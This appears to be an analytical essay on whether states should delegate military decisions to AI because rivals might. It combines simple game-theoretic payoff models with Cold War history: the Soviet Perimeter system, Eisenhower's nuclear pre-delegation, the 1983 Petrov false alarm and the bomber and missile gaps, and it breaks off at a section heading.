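# Arms races and mutual restraint in military AI command and control

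## What delegation to AI means, and why a belief about a rival matters

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort sensor data, propose targets, plan operations and, in some weapons, choose and attack targets. Delegation here means letting a machine make a military decision that can take effect without a person's approval. Governments, officers and scholars disagree about how far delegation should go, and much of the disagreement is about what other countries will do. A common argument for automating is that a rival will let machines decide, so one's own side must too. American officials have made a similar argument about authoritarian states.

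The argument combines a forecast that the rival will delegate with an inference that, if it does, our side is better off delegating too. Either can be wrong on its own. A rival might automate in a way that brings no advantage worth copying, or a state might take on the risks of automation to match a rival that never automated. To check either claim, we first need to know which decision the machines would make, because "delegation" can refer to decisions about attacking a particular target, directing forces across a battle, or using nuclear weapons.

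### The steps from advice to no human action

A military can increase a machine's role in each of these decisions in steps. With decision support, software sorts data, proposes targets or drafts plans, and a person makes the decision. With human approval, the machine prepares one complete action and waits for a person to approve it. With a human veto, the machine goes ahead unless someone stops it in time. At the last step, nobody does anything after switching the system on. Delegation begins with the human veto, because from that step on the decision takes effect without anyone's approval.

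| | Decision support | Human approval | Human veto | No human action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking a target | Software ranks possible targets and an officer picks one | The weapon proposes a target and fires only if an operator agrees | The weapon picks and attacks, and an operator can call it off | The weapon picks and attacks unsupervised |
| Directing forces | Software drafts plans and a commander chooses | Software prepares a full set of orders and a commander signs them | Orders go out automatically unless the staff cancel them | The system moves and tasks units by itself |
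| Using nuclear weapons | Software helps officers read warning data and a leader decides | The system presents a launch option and a leader must authorize it | A launch sequence runs unless a leader halts it | Launch follows from sensor readings |

Official terms are most developed for single attacks. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes operator-supervised weapons, which can begin an engagement without human input but which a person can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Academic writers describe the same range in terms of a loop. A human in the loop must approve an action, a human on the loop can intervene, and a fully automated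 system has no human in the loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly matches the two sets of terms.

None of these terms depends on how sophisticated the software is. The Israeli Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s, arguably meets the Pentagon's definition. The Turkish news outlet Anews points out that a remotely piloted drone may not meet it, because the operator may still make every decision about targets. But a person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

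The distinction between selecting a target and leaving the selection to a machine becomes unclear in fairly ordinary conditions. The Department of Defense takes a "specific target group" to mean something like a particular formation of enemy tanks, not every tank of a given model. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, the directive does not settle whether the commander or the drones selected those targets.

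How much a military delegates to a weapon depends as much on standing orders as on engineering. The American company Anduril sells Altius drones, which can carry out an entire mission under an operator's supervision. The operator still makes the final decision on each attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive cited by Just Security. New orders could presumably allow the same aircraft to attack unless the operator vetoes it, with no change that an outsider could see. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that the level of autonomy in a system "is not directly observable". Beliefs about how far a rival has delegated therefore usually rest on inference from its statements, its purchases and the wreckage of its weapons.

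The United States already openly delegates some firing decisions to machines. A Department of Defense directive exempts operator-supervised weapons from special senior review if they defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed drones by firing at objects such as incoming missiles. Most other autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The claim that the United States lets machines decide is therefore true of the last seconds of a ship's defence but probably false of offensive weapons. Just Security interprets the directive as not currently authorizing any fully autonomous offensive weapon, but notes that the Pentagon has never flatly said that it fields none. A 2026 White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

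A person can also have formal authority to approve a machine's proposals but little real control, as when an officer approves dozens of them with seconds for each. Human control means a person's real ability to understand, approve and stop a use of force, and states disagree on how much of it they should require. The American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no formal definition. US diplomats explained in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level changes with the circumstances. One threat to control is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a system either alone or with a very good but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed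 its advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

Command and control consists of the people, procedures and systems through which commanders direct forces. Decisions at this level concern which units go where, which sensor watches what and which battery fires at which incoming missile. The US military's plan for joining these systems, Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), has three pillars: sense, make sense and act. AI belongs mainly to "make sense", as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains. Software takes in and analyses information with growing speed and autonomy so that commanders can decide faster. Contractors have also built applications that automatically assign tasks to drones and propose kill chains, the sequences of steps from finding a target to striking it. Directive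 3000.09 does not cover most of these uses because it excludes systems that are not weapons.

A rival's choice to delegate command to AI matters because it could let the rival act faster. If one side's orders go out in seconds while the other side's wait for a colonel's approval, the slower side may lose fights it would otherwise have won. Pentagon officials have called this advantage operating at "machine speed". Its size remains unclear. Horowitz takes the pressure for speed seriously, but he also argues that leading in a technology matters less than using it well, and that militaries with better doctrine for using new technology have generally won in periods of technological change.

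Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the warning, decision and transmission systems for nuclear forces. According to Wellerstein (2020), the head of state has sole authority to order nuclear use in practically every nuclear-armed state. Delegating that decision to a machine would mean either having the machine decide instead of the head of state, or having it take over if the head of state is dead or out of contact. The second arrangement is a form of pre-delegation, which means authorizing subordinates or a system in advance to use weapons if nobody can reach the leaders.

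A state could also automate the warning of an attack but leave the launch order to a person. Horowitz is wary of this. An algorithm for spotting a missile attack would have to learn from simulations, because there is no large record of real nuclear attacks, and a state that trusted the algorithm completely might cut the number of watch officers or remove them from the process. If it removed them, the president would still decide whether to launch, but based on a warning that no person had checked.

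On paper, the nuclear powers have mostly renounced delegating the use of nuclear weapons to AI. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) lists statements in favour of human control by the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, but finds no agreed definitions behind them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) likewise reports limited clarity about national positions and the meaning of phrases such as "human-in-the-loop". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) expresses doubt that every nuclear power would keep humans in control, since automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, though it grants that a machine might decide more rationally than a person.

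Evidence about one of the three decisions is therefore only weak evidence about the others. A rival's use of drones that select their own targets does not prove that it would automate a launch order, and a sincere pledge about launch orders does not limit its drones. The decisions are not fully separate, because the systems are connected. Fujimoto and Benz note that one of JADC2's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3 with the rest. Still, someone who cites a rival's delegation as a reason for their own should show that the rival has delegated the same step of the same decision.

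### The security dilemma and the trust dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one state's measures for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. This can happen even if neither state wants an advantage. Suppose a state fears a surprise missile attack and automates its air defence and targeting. Its neighbour now faces a force that can strike faster than the neighbour's own officers can confer. The neighbour automates too, and the first state then has less time to react than it had before it automated.

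Analysts worry in particular about how this spiral could affect the use of nuclear weapons. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, defines strategic stability as the ability of states to go through crises without escalating to nuclear use. Horowitz describes how AI in conventional war could weaken that stability. Leaders who fear losing very quickly, perhaps before they can reach a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons, have an incentive to adopt launch on warning (firing when sensors report an attack, before anything has landed) or to pre-delegate. But he also gives the opposite case. Software that recognizes a launch sooner would give decision-makers a few more minutes, and leaders dislike limiting their own choices about escalation. He doubts that anyone has the evidence to settle the question yet.

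The security dilemma explains where the suspicion comes from. How a state should respond to its suspicion depends on how it ranks the possible outcomes, and writers on AI competition disagree about which game-theoretic model fits those rankings.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking a limit whatever the other does, so both break it and end up worse off than if both had kept it. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, presents autonomous weapons as such a dilemma. The narrator is the defence minister of a mid-sized state that is negotiating with its main rival over autonomous strike drones. If both sign and enforce a verifiable limit, they keep rough parity and lower the risk of accidental escalation. If the minister's side accepts limits while the rival quietly accelerates, the rival's swarms will dominate the region, which is the minister's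 worst outcome. If both accelerate, both pay for a dangerous arms race and suffer misfires. The scenario was invented to test AI models and isn't evidence of how ministers think, but it clearly illustrates the usual fear that a rival will secretly break a limit.

In a trust dilemma, by contrast, each side ranks mutual restraint first, meaning that both observe limits because each expects the other to, and gives it up only if it expects the other to do so. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply this to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at almost every mental task. In their payoff table, mutual cooperation is worth 10 to each side and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 2 and the rival that cooperated gets 0. (The table prints the uneven outcomes with the column player's number first. Read in the usual order, they would make cooperation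 always the best choice, which contradicts the paper's text.) The game has two Nash equilibria, or pairs of choices from which neither side gains by changing alone. Either both cooperate or both defect, depending on what each expects the other to do. Katzke and Futerman credit the idea to Robert Jervis's 1978 article on the security dilemma.

The two descriptions differ on whether a state whose rival holds back is better off delegating alone or holding back too. Katzke and Futerman can say with some confidence that holding back is better, because they assume that racing to superintelligence risks war, loss of control of the system and the end of liberal democracy at home. Software that picks targets for a drone does not carry dangers on that scale, so their answer does not automatically apply to it. For military delegation, the answer depends on how the harm from accidents compares with the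 advantage gained, and a small model can show this tradeoff.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from measurements of any real states. Two states each choose whether to keep decisions with humans or delegate them to AI. If both keep decisions with humans, each gets 4. If both delegate, each gets 2, because the advantage cancels out and the crisis becomes more dangerous. If only one delegates, it gets 5 and its rival gets 0. Any state that delegates also loses c, the expected harm from accidents in which its own machines cause friendly fire, mistaken attacks or unwanted escalation.

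| Payoff to a state | Rival keeps human decision | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps human decision | 4 | 0 |
| Delegates | 5 − c | 2 − c |

Let p be the state's estimate of the probability that the rival will delegate. Keeping the decision with humans is then worth 4(1 − p) on average, while delegating is worth 5(1 − p) + 2p − c, or 5 − 3p − c. Keeping the decision with humans is better when 4 − 4p > 5 − 3p − c, which simplifies to p < c − 1.

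If c is below 1, the right-hand side is negative, and no probability can be smaller than that. The state therefore delegates even if it is certain that the rival will not. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which beliefs about the rival don't affect the state's choice. If c is above 2, the condition holds for every p. The state keeps the decision with humans even if it is certain that the rival has delegated, because delegating too would bring it less than the 0 it already gets. In this range, a state can be right that its rival will let machines decide but wrong to conclude that it must do the same. If c is between 1 and 2, the state faces the trust dilemma, the only case in which its choice depends on its belief about the rival.

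If c is 1.2, the threshold is 0.2, so the state delegates when it thinks the chance that its rival will delegate is more than one in five. If c is 1.5, the threshold is 0.5. For a state that puts the chance at 0.3, keeping human decision is worth 2.8 in either case, while delegating is worth 2.9 if c is 1.2 and 2.6 if c is 1.5. The state therefore delegates in the first case but not in the second. Its belief about the rival is the same in both, and its choice changes only because it considers its own machines more dangerous in the second.

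In the case of 1.2, both states may delegate even though each thinks the other will probably hold back. If each puts the chance that the other will delegate at 0.3, both delegate and get 0.8 apiece, when they could have had 4 by both holding back. A state that delegates against a rival that held back loses 0.2 (it gets 3.8 instead of 4), while a state that holds back against a rival that delegated loses 0.8 (it gets 0 instead of 0.8), so a cautious planner guards against the larger loss by delegating. The planner's calculation leaves out the harm to the rival, which falls from 4 to 0 if it held back. Afterwards, each government can cite the other's delegation as proof that it judged correctly.

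Public statements also affect these beliefs. An official who announces that the rival will delegate, and that "we" must therefore follow, also tells the rival what to expect from "us". Suppose that c is 1.5 and the rival had put the chance of our delegating at 0.4. It was going to keep human decision, which scored 2.4 against 2.3 for delegating. If the announcement raises its estimate to 0.6, delegating wins by 1.7 to 1.6, and the official's forecast, which was false when made, becomes true at least partly because of the announcement.

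Reassurance can work through the same threshold. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They distinguish between conveying information about one's intentions and changing one's own incentives. In the example, information lowers the rival's p, which only has to fall below a half if c is 1.5. Patell and Guest similarly observe that merely raising an adversary's confidence might keep it from starting a preventive war. Changing incentives alters the payoffs. If a government would lose 0.9 politically by breaking a public pledge, and its accident cost is 1.2, it loses 2.1 in all by delegating, and a rival that knows this can stop worrying that it will delegate.

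It is hard to know whether a government will keep its pledge, however, because an aggressive government could make the same pledge and break it once it had more to gain than to lose. Patell and Guest think this problem is especially severe for their subject, where the gains might be enormous. The gains from battlefield software are presumably smaller, so the ordinary risk to a government's reputation may do more to deter a breach, but only if others can observe the breach.

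### Repetition and late detection

States interact repeatedly, which can make restraint possible even when it would fail in a single round. Suppose c = 0, the worst case, in which delegation causes no accidents and is always the better choice in a single round. Suppose also that both states keep decisions in human hands as long as neither sees the other delegate. If one cheats, the other does not notice for n rounds, after which both delegate permanently. A discount factor d, between 0 and 1, measures how much a state values the next round relative to the present one.

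A state that keeps to the arrangement gets 4 in every round, worth 4/(1 − d) in total. A state that cheats gets 5 in each of the n unseen rounds and 2 in each round after that. The unseen rounds are worth 5(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d) and the rest are worth 2dⁿ/(1 − d). Restraint holds if keeping to the arrangement is worth at least as much as cheating. Multiplying both totals by (1 − d) reduces this condition to 4 ≥ 5 − 3dⁿ, or dⁿ ≥ 1/3.

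With d at 0.9, restraint survives a detection delay of up to 10 rounds, because 0.9 to the tenth power is about 0.35, just above the required 1/3, and the eleventh power is about 0.31. With d at 0.7, it survives a delay of only 3 rounds. Patience and quick detection can therefore substitute for each other, up to a point. An accident cost also helps, even one too small to matter in a single round. If c is 0.5, the requirement falls from 1/3 to 1/6, and with d at 0.9 restraint survives a delay of up to 17 rounds.

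The delay could be long for autonomy, because it is hard to see from outside how autonomously a weapon is operating. Fujimoto and Benz note that AI has no equivalent yet of the physical measurements that inspectors use on missiles. The model also applies only if the victim's losses stay hidden for those n rounds. This is plausible in peacetime, when the loss is worse odds in a war that has not happened, but much less plausible once fighting starts.

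The discount factor also depends on politics. Patell and Guest observe that states usually hold one another to account through repeated dealings, which requires a future in which to do so. A government that expects war within the year, or expects the other side to gain a decisive lead, gives the future little weight. At a discount factor of 0.5, restraint survives only one unseen round. Patell and Guest also stress that a state's intentions can change when its personnel change. A rival's good record under one leadership is then weak evidence about the next, and the threat of punishment ten years after a breach may not deter officials who will have left office by then.

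### What the example leaves out

The model allows only two choices, but real militaries can choose among all the steps in the table above. A state might let machines intercept missiles, require human approval for strikes on vehicles and keep software away from launch orders. Its rival then has to judge how much the state delegates and decide how far to go in response. Finer steps could help, because a state can match one of its rival's moves without matching them all. They could also make restraint harder to define. Two states may each believe they are keeping humans in charge of decisions, while one requires a person to approve every target and the other only gives a person a veto over a swarm.

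The payoffs may also differ between the two sides. Suppose one state has an accident cost of 1.5 and its rival has one of 0.5. The rival delegates whatever the first state does. If the first state understands this, it delegates too, because a payoff of 0.5 is better than 0. A government with a low accident cost can therefore lead another to delegate when it would have preferred restraint, and the second government's goodwill doesn't change the result. Horowitz gives a reason to expect such differences in the nuclear case. States that are confident of their second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, have little reason to accept the risks of automation. Those that feel vulnerable (he mentions North Korea and, with more hesitation, Pakistan) may find it tempting. He thinks autocrats who distrust their own soldiers might too. The accident cost probably also depends on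 the decision being automated, and is low for missile defence and very high for a nuclear launch order. If c for nuclear launch is above 2 for most governments, most would have no reason to automate their launch orders in response to a rival doing so, however alarming the news.

The example also treats c as known, though it is the number governments are most likely to get wrong. Horowitz sketches three stages in the life of a new technology. First people trust it more than it deserves, then, often after accidents, less than it deserves, and with experience their trust comes to match its performance. Militaries have some protection against the first stage because they test their equipment, and the difficulty of validating AI is a main obstacle to its adoption in the American armed forces. But enthusiasm can lead them to adopt a system before they have tested it enough, and in the model an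 error about c can do more damage than an error about the rival. Suppose the true accident cost is 1.5 but both governments believe it is 0.9. Each then thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma when it is in a trust dilemma. Both delegate, and each gets 0.5 when it could have had 4. Hotlines, pledges or inspections that told them about each other's intentions would not have stopped them, because at 0.9 each would have delegated even against a rival it trusted completely.

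## The Soviet Perimeter system and the missile gap

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each had to guess how many nuclear weapons the other had and how far it had delegated their use. Historians can now check some of these guesses against archives and interviews with retired officers. Writers on military AI often mention the Soviet system Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which could order a retaliatory strike after an attack had killed the country's leaders. The better evidence suggests that Perimeter was less automatic than in the popular account, which describes a machine that would have ordered the strike by itself. Perimeter did, however, remove many people from the process.

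### How Perimeter worked

Soviet leaders feared decapitation, an attack that would kill them before they could order a response. Hoffman, in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, traces the fear back to Leonid Brezhnev's time. According to an interview published by Daily Kos (2009), it took hold in the late 1970s, when NATO was preparing to put Pershing II missiles in Europe. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) interviewed Cold War planners for the Pentagon-funded collection *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*. Vitalii Kataev, a former Central Committee official, told them that the Pershings could only have been aimed at the leadership, because they could not reach most Soviet missiles.

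Decapitation was a particular problem for Soviet strategy. In the late 1960s, a government commission recommended absorbing an attack before retaliating, according to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025). That plan fails if nobody is left to give the order, and Perimeter was a backup for this situation. Podvig (2025), *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) and *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describe its steps roughly as follows.

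1. In a crisis, the leadership sends a preliminary command. Soviet combat systems could not physically carry out a launch order in peacetime, and this command made them able to. It also authorized a reserve command post to order a launch under certain conditions.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as radiation, ground shocks and changes in air pressure.
3. The system checks whether it still has a link to the leadership and the General Staff.
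4. If there have been explosions and the link is dead, launch authority passes to officers in a protected bunker.
5. Special command rockets take off and, during a flight of about 30 minutes, broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

The Soviet Union tested the last step on 13 November 1984. Blair, a nuclear specialist who had interviewed designers and operators of the system, writes that a radio station near Moscow sent an order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to a long-range missile there, which left its silo and flew to Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, and took them for an unremarkable test.

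The rockets were not unusual. The United States had a similar system, the Emergency Rocket Communications System, as The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* points out. The dispute is about who or what would have launched the Soviet rockets.

### How much of it was automatic

Blair writes that a small team at the radio station had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automated, but he doesn't say whether the team could refuse. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, went further in a December 1992 interview with Hines, saying that the system would launch every remaining missile even if all the leaders and command centres were gone, and that nobody needed to push a button. When Hines asked whether an earthquake could trigger the system by accident, Korobushin answered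 that it was off and would be activated only in a crisis.

Nine months later, Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, contradicted him. Surikov told Hines and colleagues that he and his subordinates had designed the automatic trigger, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the General Staff, had rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, cite a third witness, General Andrian Danilevich, who said the Soviets had stopped work on such systems because they were too dangerous and unreliable. But they also note that several interviewees said the trigger had been deployed for use in crises.

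Surikov seems more believable than Korobushin because he was admitting that his superiors had rejected his own design. Korobushin was answering a question about an American policy that press accounts had linked to early strikes on Soviet leaders, and he may have wanted an American to hear that such strikes would have been futile. Both records are based on the interviewer's notes, so neither man's exact wording is certain.

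Soviet documents also support Surikov's version. Podvig reports that officials in the 1980s discussed switching on an automatic mode in a "threatening period" and telling the adversary they had done so. The idea did not win enough support among the leadership, and the command system never operated that way. Someone in the chain of command would have had to assess the situation, even with the leaders out of contact. A West Hawaii Today (2012) article on Valery Yarynich, the colonel assigned to perfect the system, calls Perimeter "partially automatic" and dates its entry into service to 1985. If Akhromeev rejected the trigger soon after he became chief in September 1984, Perimeter probably entered service without it.

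Perimeter therefore most likely pre-delegated launch authority to a few officers and automated the delivery of their order. Podvig cautions that nobody knows how much freedom those officers had to refuse. The command rockets sent orders directly to the missiles, so the crews in the field, some of whom might have hesitated, would have had no part in the launch. It is probably correct to say that Perimeter had a human in the loop, but almost nobody besides those few officers would have had any choice.

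The Soviet government kept all this secret, even though a threat can't deter someone who has never heard of it. Survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automation can make a nuclear threat more credible, but only a known system could have that effect. The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes the journalist Nicholas Thompson, who explains that the Soviets were secretive by habit and feared that the Americans would find a way to disable the system. But he also argues that they built it "to deter themselves". A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning.

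Blair wrote in the *New York Times* in October 1993, almost two years after the Soviet Union dissolved, that Russia still kept the system on combat alert and was modernizing it. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* relays a 2009 report that says the same. Schwartz and Horowitz say only that the system may still be active in some form. Podvig notes that Russian doctrine has explicitly allowed nuclear use on warning of a missile attack since 2020, but he suspects that the basic procedures are still the Soviet ones. There is no public proof of whether Russia has since removed the officers.

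### American pre-delegation

The United States gave officers advance instructions authorising them to use nuclear weapons almost 30 years before Perimeter entered service. President Dwight Eisenhower started in the mid-1950s with nuclear weapons for air defence. The National Security Archive, a research institute that obtained many of the documents, describes the permitted use against incoming bombers as "almost automatic".

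Eisenhower signed an authorization in May 1957 that led to broader instructions. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) shows that these instructions let a few top commanders, including the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe, use nuclear weapons after a major attack if they could not reach the president in time. This included conventional attacks, so the commander in Europe could have responded with nuclear weapons if Soviet-led troops had overrun American forces in West Germany with tanks and artillery. His authority lasted only until he could contact the president or a successor.

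Eisenhower worried about the wording and repeatedly tightened it. He thought that giving such authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", and he wanted only six or seven people to read the instructions. They were kept secret partly because his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, feared that allied governments would hear of them and try to restrict American nuclear weapons or expel American troops.

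Later presidents kept the arrangement. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) describes the orders in place by the 1960s, code-named Furtherance. If the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, commanders were to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and regardless of which country was responsible. In October 1968 Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, told Johnson that this "was dangerous", and Johnson approved a change the next day. The new orders allowed a limited response against the country that had attacked, and required commanders to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.

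The old Furtherance orders show that a rule can be mechanical even when people apply it. A commander who obeyed them would have attacked China over a Soviet accident, as a badly written program would. Unlike a program, he could have disobeyed, but it would be unwise to rely on disobedience from an officer chosen for carrying out orders.

Outsiders learned of American pre-delegation even more slowly than they learned of Perimeter. Burr traces perhaps the earliest published reference to 1983, and the first documents came out in 1998. It is still not public whether any of it survives. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, say that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances, and the Los Angeles Times article *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cites unnamed sources who said in 1998 that some elements remained. Blair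 says the American version had less gadgetry than the Soviet one but spread launch authority more widely. Podvig likewise finds that Soviet control over nuclear use was centralized from the start. On this evidence, the democracy delegated earlier and to more people than the dictatorship, which automated more of what happened after the decision.

### The false alarm of September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported several missiles coming from the United States. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, looked for visual confirmation, found none and judged the alarm to be false. He is usually credited with preventing a nuclear war. Schwartz and Horowitz write that he decided not to pass the warning up the chain of command, but Podvig writes that he told the higher command centre he judged the alarm to be an error. If Podvig is right,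 Petrov's superiors could have overruled him, so the outcome did not depend on him alone.

Even if Petrov had believed the satellites, a launch would probably not have followed, because by two accounts of Soviet procedure, satellite data alone was not supposed to be enough. In Podvig's account, an alarm led to a conference call among the leaders, who could then send the preliminary command but would normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before ordering a launch. Korobushin described a much faster system, built to fire while American missiles were still in the air, which could send an order from Moscow to every launch site in 13 seconds. But he also said that the military did not treat an attack as confirmed until radar had detected the missiles, about 14 minutes before the first impact.

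Fear might still have led the Soviets to override procedure. History News Network's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare* quotes a secret speech in which Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, made it the agency's main objective from 1981 not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. General Gelii Batenin told Hines and colleagues that he could not recall a tenser period since the Cuban missile crisis, but his former chief, Akhromeev, denied that anyone had thought war was imminent.

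Petrov's correct distrust of the satellite warning is good evidence that a person can catch a machine's error, but weaker evidence that people usually will. Schwartz and Horowitz worry that the next officer in his position will simply trust the machine, and experiments on automation bias give some support to that worry. Perimeter was not yet in service, but even if it had been, the false warning probably would not have triggered it, because its conditions included actual explosions and a broken link to the leadership.

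### The bomber gap and the missile gap

American estimates of Soviet forces in the 1950s were very wrong, even though it should be easier to judge how many weapons a rival has than who is authorized to fire them.

| | American estimate | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet heavy bombers around 1960 | 700 to 800 in the higher projections of 1955 and 1956 | Fewer than 200 |
| Soviet intercontinental missiles in 1961 or 1962 | Possibly 500, according to estimates of 1957 and 1958 | Four operational launchers at Plesetsk in 1961, plus test pads |

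The bomber gap began partly with a trick at a Moscow air show in July 1955. According to the usual account, ten new bombers flew past, circled out of sight and returned with eight more, so observers counted 28. Analysts assumed Soviet factories would build as many as they could. American U-2 spy planes, which began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956, photographed far fewer bombers than expected. By then Congress had voted some $900 million more for the Air Force than Eisenhower wanted, much of it for B-52 bombers.

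The missile gap grew out of the same habit of treating what the Soviets could build as what they would build. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. But his first intercontinental missile, the R-7, needed an enormous launch pad and hours of fuelling, and he chose to wait for a better one. U-2 flights covered too little territory to prove that missiles were absent, and Eisenhower would not reveal the flights to answer his critics. Estimates fell gradually, and in September 1961 satellite photographs brought the national estimate down to between 10 and 25 launchers, when the United States had dozens of intercontinental missiles and at least 80 more missiles on submarines.

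Several people gained from the error. Khrushchev gained prestige from missiles he didn't have. The US Air Force, whose estimates were usually the highest, could argue for more money. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary, pressed the issue with help from a former aide who worked for the maker of the Atlas missile. The Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy* lists a top-secret letter he sent to Eisenhower about it. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. As president he sped up the Minuteman and Polaris programmes, which eventually reached 1,000 missiles in silos and 656 on submarines. The mistake can't explain all of the buildup, because Eisenhower had already started both programmes and Kennedy kept building after the gap had vanished. But his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said in 1967 that the United States would not have built such a large arsenal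 if it had known what the Soviets planned.

The missile gap actually favoured the United States. Akhromeev told Hines that the Soviet Union could not have responded massively to an American attack in 1962, and could do so only from the late 1960s. The Soviets then built more missiles than the Americans but, as Burr and Savranskaya report, still did not feel safe. They also overestimated American industrial capacity. Sergei Blagovolin, a Soviet economist, recalled working in about 1971 on an estimate that American industry could produce 50 nuclear submarines and 50,000 tanks a year within months of mobilizing. Officials used that estimate to justify Soviet arms programmes for more than a decade.

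Both sides misjudged each other's intentions. The interview study concluded that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated the chance that Moscow would strike first if it saw an American attack coming. It attributed the overestimate partly to their failure to see how far the Soviet arms industry was driving production for its own benefit, though Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not fully persuaded about the industry's role. Soviet officers saw that American missile silos were lightly protected and close together, and inferred that the missiles were meant for a first strike. That inference was wrong, although American war plans did include a pre-emptive option.

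### How far the precedents apply to AI

Both countries seem to have delegated in response to the other's weapons, not because they believed the other had delegated. Eisenhower's instructions dealt with surprise attack and broken communications, and Perimeter dealt with decapitation. Both governments also hid their arrangements, so neither had much to copy. The Cold War is therefore a good precedent for a security dilemma that pushes states towards delegation, but it does little to support the claim that a state must delegate because its rival does.

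Perimeter let leaders wait, because retaliation no longer depended on their surviving, whereas most military AI is meant to speed up decisions, which may leave people less time to doubt a warning. Some scholars have proposed an American Dead Hand, arguing that newer weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, leave too little time to respond. Schwartz and Horowitz add that Perimeter followed fixed rules that an engineer could read, while a machine learning system infers its behaviour from data and is much harder to inspect. Perimeter's record is also little evidence of reliability, because no nuclear attack ever tested it.

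The missile gap closed because launch pads could be counted in photographs, but photographs can't reveal a standing order, and the Americans who tracked the 1984 Perimeter test did not understand what they had seen. Perimeter stayed out of public view for about 8 years after it entered service, and American pre-delegation for about 26 years after the 1957 authorization. In the earlier model of repeated dealings, with no accident cost, a discount factor of 0.9 and one round per year, restraint survives a detection delay of 10 years. Perimeter's delay would have been short enough for restraint to survive, but the American delay would have been far too long. Intelligence services may have known more than the public did, so the real delays could have been shorter. But software that changes a weapon's autonomy should be at least as easy to hide as Eisenhower's pre-delegation instructions.

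The politics of the gaps probably carry over to AI more directly. An estimate of what a rival's AI industry could do is easily mistaken for an estimate of what its army will do, and the armed services and companies that would profit from a response have little reason to correct the mistake. Chinese analysts can make the same error about American AI. More encouragingly, delegation is easier to undo than a missile force. Johnson approved the change to the Furtherance orders less than three weeks after his defence secretary recommended it in writing, whereas the United States still had about 1,000 missiles in silos when the Cold War ended. But a later president could have changed the orders back just as quickly, and Moscow would not have known.

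## The American claim that authoritarian rivals will remove the human

Since at least 2015, American officials have argued that authoritarian governments will let machines make military decisions more readily than democracies will. The idea began as one official's guess about political culture. Within five years, a secretary of defense used a version of it to argue for adopting AI faster, though he had little better evidence for it than the first official had.

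### Robert Work's hypothesis

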